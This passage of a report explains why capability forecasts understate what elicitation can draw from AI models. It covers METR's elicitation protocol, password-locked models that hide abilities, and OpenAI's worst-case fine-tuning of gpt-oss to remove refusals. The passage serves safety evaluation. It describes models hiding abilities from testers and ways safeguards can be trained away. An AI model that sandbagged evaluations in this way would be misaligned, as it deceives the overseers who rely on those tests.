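| Top request in 1,000, ordinary use | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Top request in 100,000, ordinary use | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Typical request, after training against refusals | 70% | 2% |

The forecast for ordinary use was correct for both models, but only one of them is dangerous if someone can retrain it. A better extrapolation would not have distinguished them, because the forecast uses only the rate of useful answers, which was the same for both. Reading the rare replies that were not refusals would give some evidence, and training a copy of each model would give much clearer evidence.

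The same can happen with forecasts across model sizes, since a correct prediction of the prompted threshold does not reveal the fine-tuned one.

### Why such forecasts understate danger, and when they do not

The general argument assumes that a forecast describes the conditions its data came from. This is hard to dispute, since none of the formulas above has a term for changed weights or better tools.

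It also assumes that elicitation can raise performance well above its ordinary level. The fine-tuning experiments are strong evidence of this for base models, and the password-locked models are strong evidence of it for abilities that a developer has trained a model to hide. For other abilities of finished models, the evidence varies by task.

Someone must also be willing and able to do the work. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Fine-tuning a closed model requires stealing the weights, getting help from an insider or using a fine-tuning service. Ordinary users of a closed model can still write better prompts, build scaffolds and make many attempts.

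Finally, the forecaster must be unable to correct for the gap afterwards. They could correct for it if elicitation always added ten points, but the gap depends on the task, the model's scale and what its developer has already trained it to do, so a gap measured on last year's model may be wrong for the next one.

If all of this holds, the forecast understates what the most capable user could get from the model and predicts the ability's arrival too late. It can still be right for the question it was meant to answer. A company that wants to know how often its chat service will give out harmful instructions needs the rate in ordinary use, and a fine-tuned copy's score would be of little use.

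The gap may also be small when a developer has already trained a model well for the kind of task being tested, as METR tentatively concluded from its GPT-4 experiment. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares OpenAI models in a bare command-line scaffold and in OpenAI's Codex on a software repair test. Codex added 25 points for GPT-5 but only 4 for the later GPT-5.4. It still added 12 and 15 points for the small versions of GPT-5.4, so release date alone doesn't explain the change.

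Heavy fine-tuning can instead overstate a model's abilities, because with enough data it teaches new ones. The result then shows what an attacker with the same data, skill and budget could do. Jones and colleagues add that searching for a behaviour by optimisation can find cases too rare to occur in use. It can also miss cases that do occur if the tester optimises for the wrong thing.

The argument is therefore strongest for models with public weights and for abilities that a developer has suppressed or never trained for. It is weakest for tasks such as programming, where developers already do much of the elicitation.

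### Agent forecasts at two levels of elicitation

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made separate forecasts for simple (low-elicitation) and highly optimised (high-elicitation) agents. Their low-elicitation agent had a command line, Python and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. For high elicitation, they added the best published results to their own. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their low-elicitation agent and 62% in the best public agent.

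The method has two steps. A straight line predicts the best models' Elo rating, a measure of how often people prefer a model's replies to those of others, from the release date. An S-shaped curve then converts the rating into a benchmark score:

Elo = c · date + d

Score = 1 / (1 + e^−(e₁ · Elo + f))

Here c, d, e₁ and f are fitted constants. The researchers compared six such methods on older results from 38 models. This one had the second-lowest typical error, about 9.5 percentage points, and they chose it because the ratings were public for almost all leading models. In some of these checks, they forecast only two months ahead.

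The table compares their forecasts for January 2026 with the best scores at the end of 2025, as reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Cybench is a set of professional cybersecurity challenges. RE-Bench contains machine learning research tasks, and a score of 1 matches human experts.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best score reached |
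|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was about six points too high, and every other forecast was too low. On Cybench, even the high forecast was 16 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had noted that few people had yet tried to elicit models' best performance on this benchmark, so the published results were a poor guide to what stronger elicitation could do. On RE-Bench, where the score comes from only five of the seven tasks, they had centrally forecast that agents would match experts around December 2026, a year later than agents actually did.

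The best scores come from better set-ups than the low forecasts cover, so they are not a fair test of those forecasts. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) is a closer comparison because it gives every model only a command line. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025, each solved 76.4%, which is 22 points above the low forecast. It is also less than five points below the best score with any set-up, where Pimpale and colleagues had predicted a gap of 33. The comparison is still inexact, because Vals AI used a different scaffold and set token limits as high as possible.

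Better performance with low elicitation thus closed much of the gap, probably because developers had since trained their models to reason and to work as agents. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their curves almost entirely to models without reasoning training, and warned that this might make the forecasts too low. Forecasts can therefore be too low even for performance with low elicitation, because developers build earlier elicitation techniques into later models.

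Later results point the same way. The low forecast was that simple agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028, but by September 2026 ten models had passed that mark in Vals AI's simple scaffold, and the best had reached 97%. The high forecast of March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, fits these results. Steel.dev cautions on another leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified*, that the test is less informative about the strongest models once scores near the ceiling or solutions have got into the training data. Some of the apparent progress may come from solutions in the training data.

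People who forecast the same benchmarks also had mixed results. In a survey of 421 forecasters that Epoch AI describes, the median predictions for the end of 2025 were 88% on SWE-bench Verified, 62% on Cybench and 1.1 on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench prediction was almost exactly right, but the Cybench prediction was 20 points too low.

### Safety margins and elicitation protocols

Evaluators can reduce the problem by doing more elicitation before they test and by leaving a margin for whatever they missed. An example protocol from METR (2024) does both. The evaluator measures a model's ability, raises the result to allow for later elicitation and scaling, and compares the raised figure with a danger threshold. The size of the margin depends on the decision, since it needs to cover outside fine-tuning if the developer publishes the weights and the extra compute if the developer trains a larger model.

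METR sorts tasks into levels by how long they take people, each level covering tasks four times as long as the one before. It adds up the average success rates over the levels to get L, and converts this into a time horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, an agent has success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels and zero on higher ones. The sum of these rates, L, is 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours. If better elicitation raised the sum by 0.5, the horizon would double to 3.4 hours. Because a fixed gain in the sum multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor, the margin for better elicitation should also be a multiple of the horizon.

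METR thought at the time that a model with a time horizon below one hour was very unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, even after a fourfold increase in compute. This judgment doesn't help much with current models, because the best ones now reliably complete much longer tasks in AISI's security tests.

METR's accompanying guidelines explain how to elicit ability without trying every possible technique. The evaluator first fine-tunes the model for instruction following, tool use and basic agency, then examines why it still fails. METR calls refusals, software bugs and badly formatted commands spurious failures, because a little training or a small repair would remove them. The evaluator has to fix them or count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, the evaluator tries to improve it on practice tasks but counts failures on the final test as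 real. Some fixes help on one task and hurt on another. For example, telling an agent to check its work more carefully can hurt when it is short of tokens. The evaluator can either patch these cases during the test or try to solve the most important ones beforehand.

At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. METR suggests checking this later by having another team try to do better. It also suggests running the procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the lock lowers the final score. The guidelines also guard against overestimates, for example by excluding tasks whose solutions the model has demonstrably memorised. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations informed guesses.

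The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in 2025, focuses on how to run such experiments well. Its checklist asks researchers to set a proper baseline, run a pilot study and keep test material out of the training data. It also asks them to report techniques that didn't work, which helps correct the bias in the published record. The institute matches the elicitation to attackers with different levels of skill, knowledge and computing power. It also thinks that elicited scores may be a cheap way to predict what future models will be able to do, which is the idea behind the emergence law. It presents this as a promising direction but reports no results.

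### Worst-case tests of an open-weight model

OpenAI applied the argument about fine-tuned copies before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. It used its own reinforcement learning methods to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker with expert knowledge, relevant data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

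Training a copy of the model not to refuse cut its refusal rate to nearly zero, with little loss of general ability. On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned copy beat the human experts. Testing only the released model on those questions would have been useless for measuring what an attacker could achieve. On finding errors in laboratory protocols, however, the copy scored below the experts even after training for that task. Letting several copies vote on the answer did not help on the two biology tests where the researchers tried it.

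Overall, the fine-tuned gpt-oss model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 in the company's own tests and about as well as o3 in outside biology tests. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which it considers a model able to add significantly to the risk of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach that level either.

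Wallace and colleagues did not expect large changes in general ability, because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. Their results are evidence about models like this, and a base model could have gained much more. They also compared gpt-oss with other companies' open models but gave those models no extra training, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with them. Since nobody can recall published weights, a safety margin for an open model has to cover elicitation methods that don't exist yet.

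### Company practice and the EU code

OpenAI states in its gpt-oss model card that a rigorous assessment of an open model should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify it, including by fine-tuning.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring companies that sign it to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). These methods must minimise the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it, and match both what likely misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. Examples include more computation per answer, scaffolding, tools, prompting and fine-tuning. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) generally lets signatories use less advanced methods only where these can conclusively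 rule out a systemic risk.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing the code is voluntary and that a company can show in other ways that it meets the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026. The code doesn't prescribe a numerical margin, and "state of the art" will change as methods improve. Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers looks for concrete practices instead, such as flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests.

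Outside evaluators often can't do this work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often let evaluators only send queries and read the replies, and give them days instead of weeks. Two outside groups had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More access and time would help evaluators find abilities they now miss and make them less likely to overstate a danger.

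Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for evaluators. They match the highest level, the only one that allows fine-tuning, to the code's wording about "more innovative" processes. They match the middle level, which gives partial access to the model's internal workings, to "the state of the art". On that reading, a company could give outside evaluators state-of-the-art access without letting them fine-tune the model, so they couldn't run the test that separated Model A from Model B.
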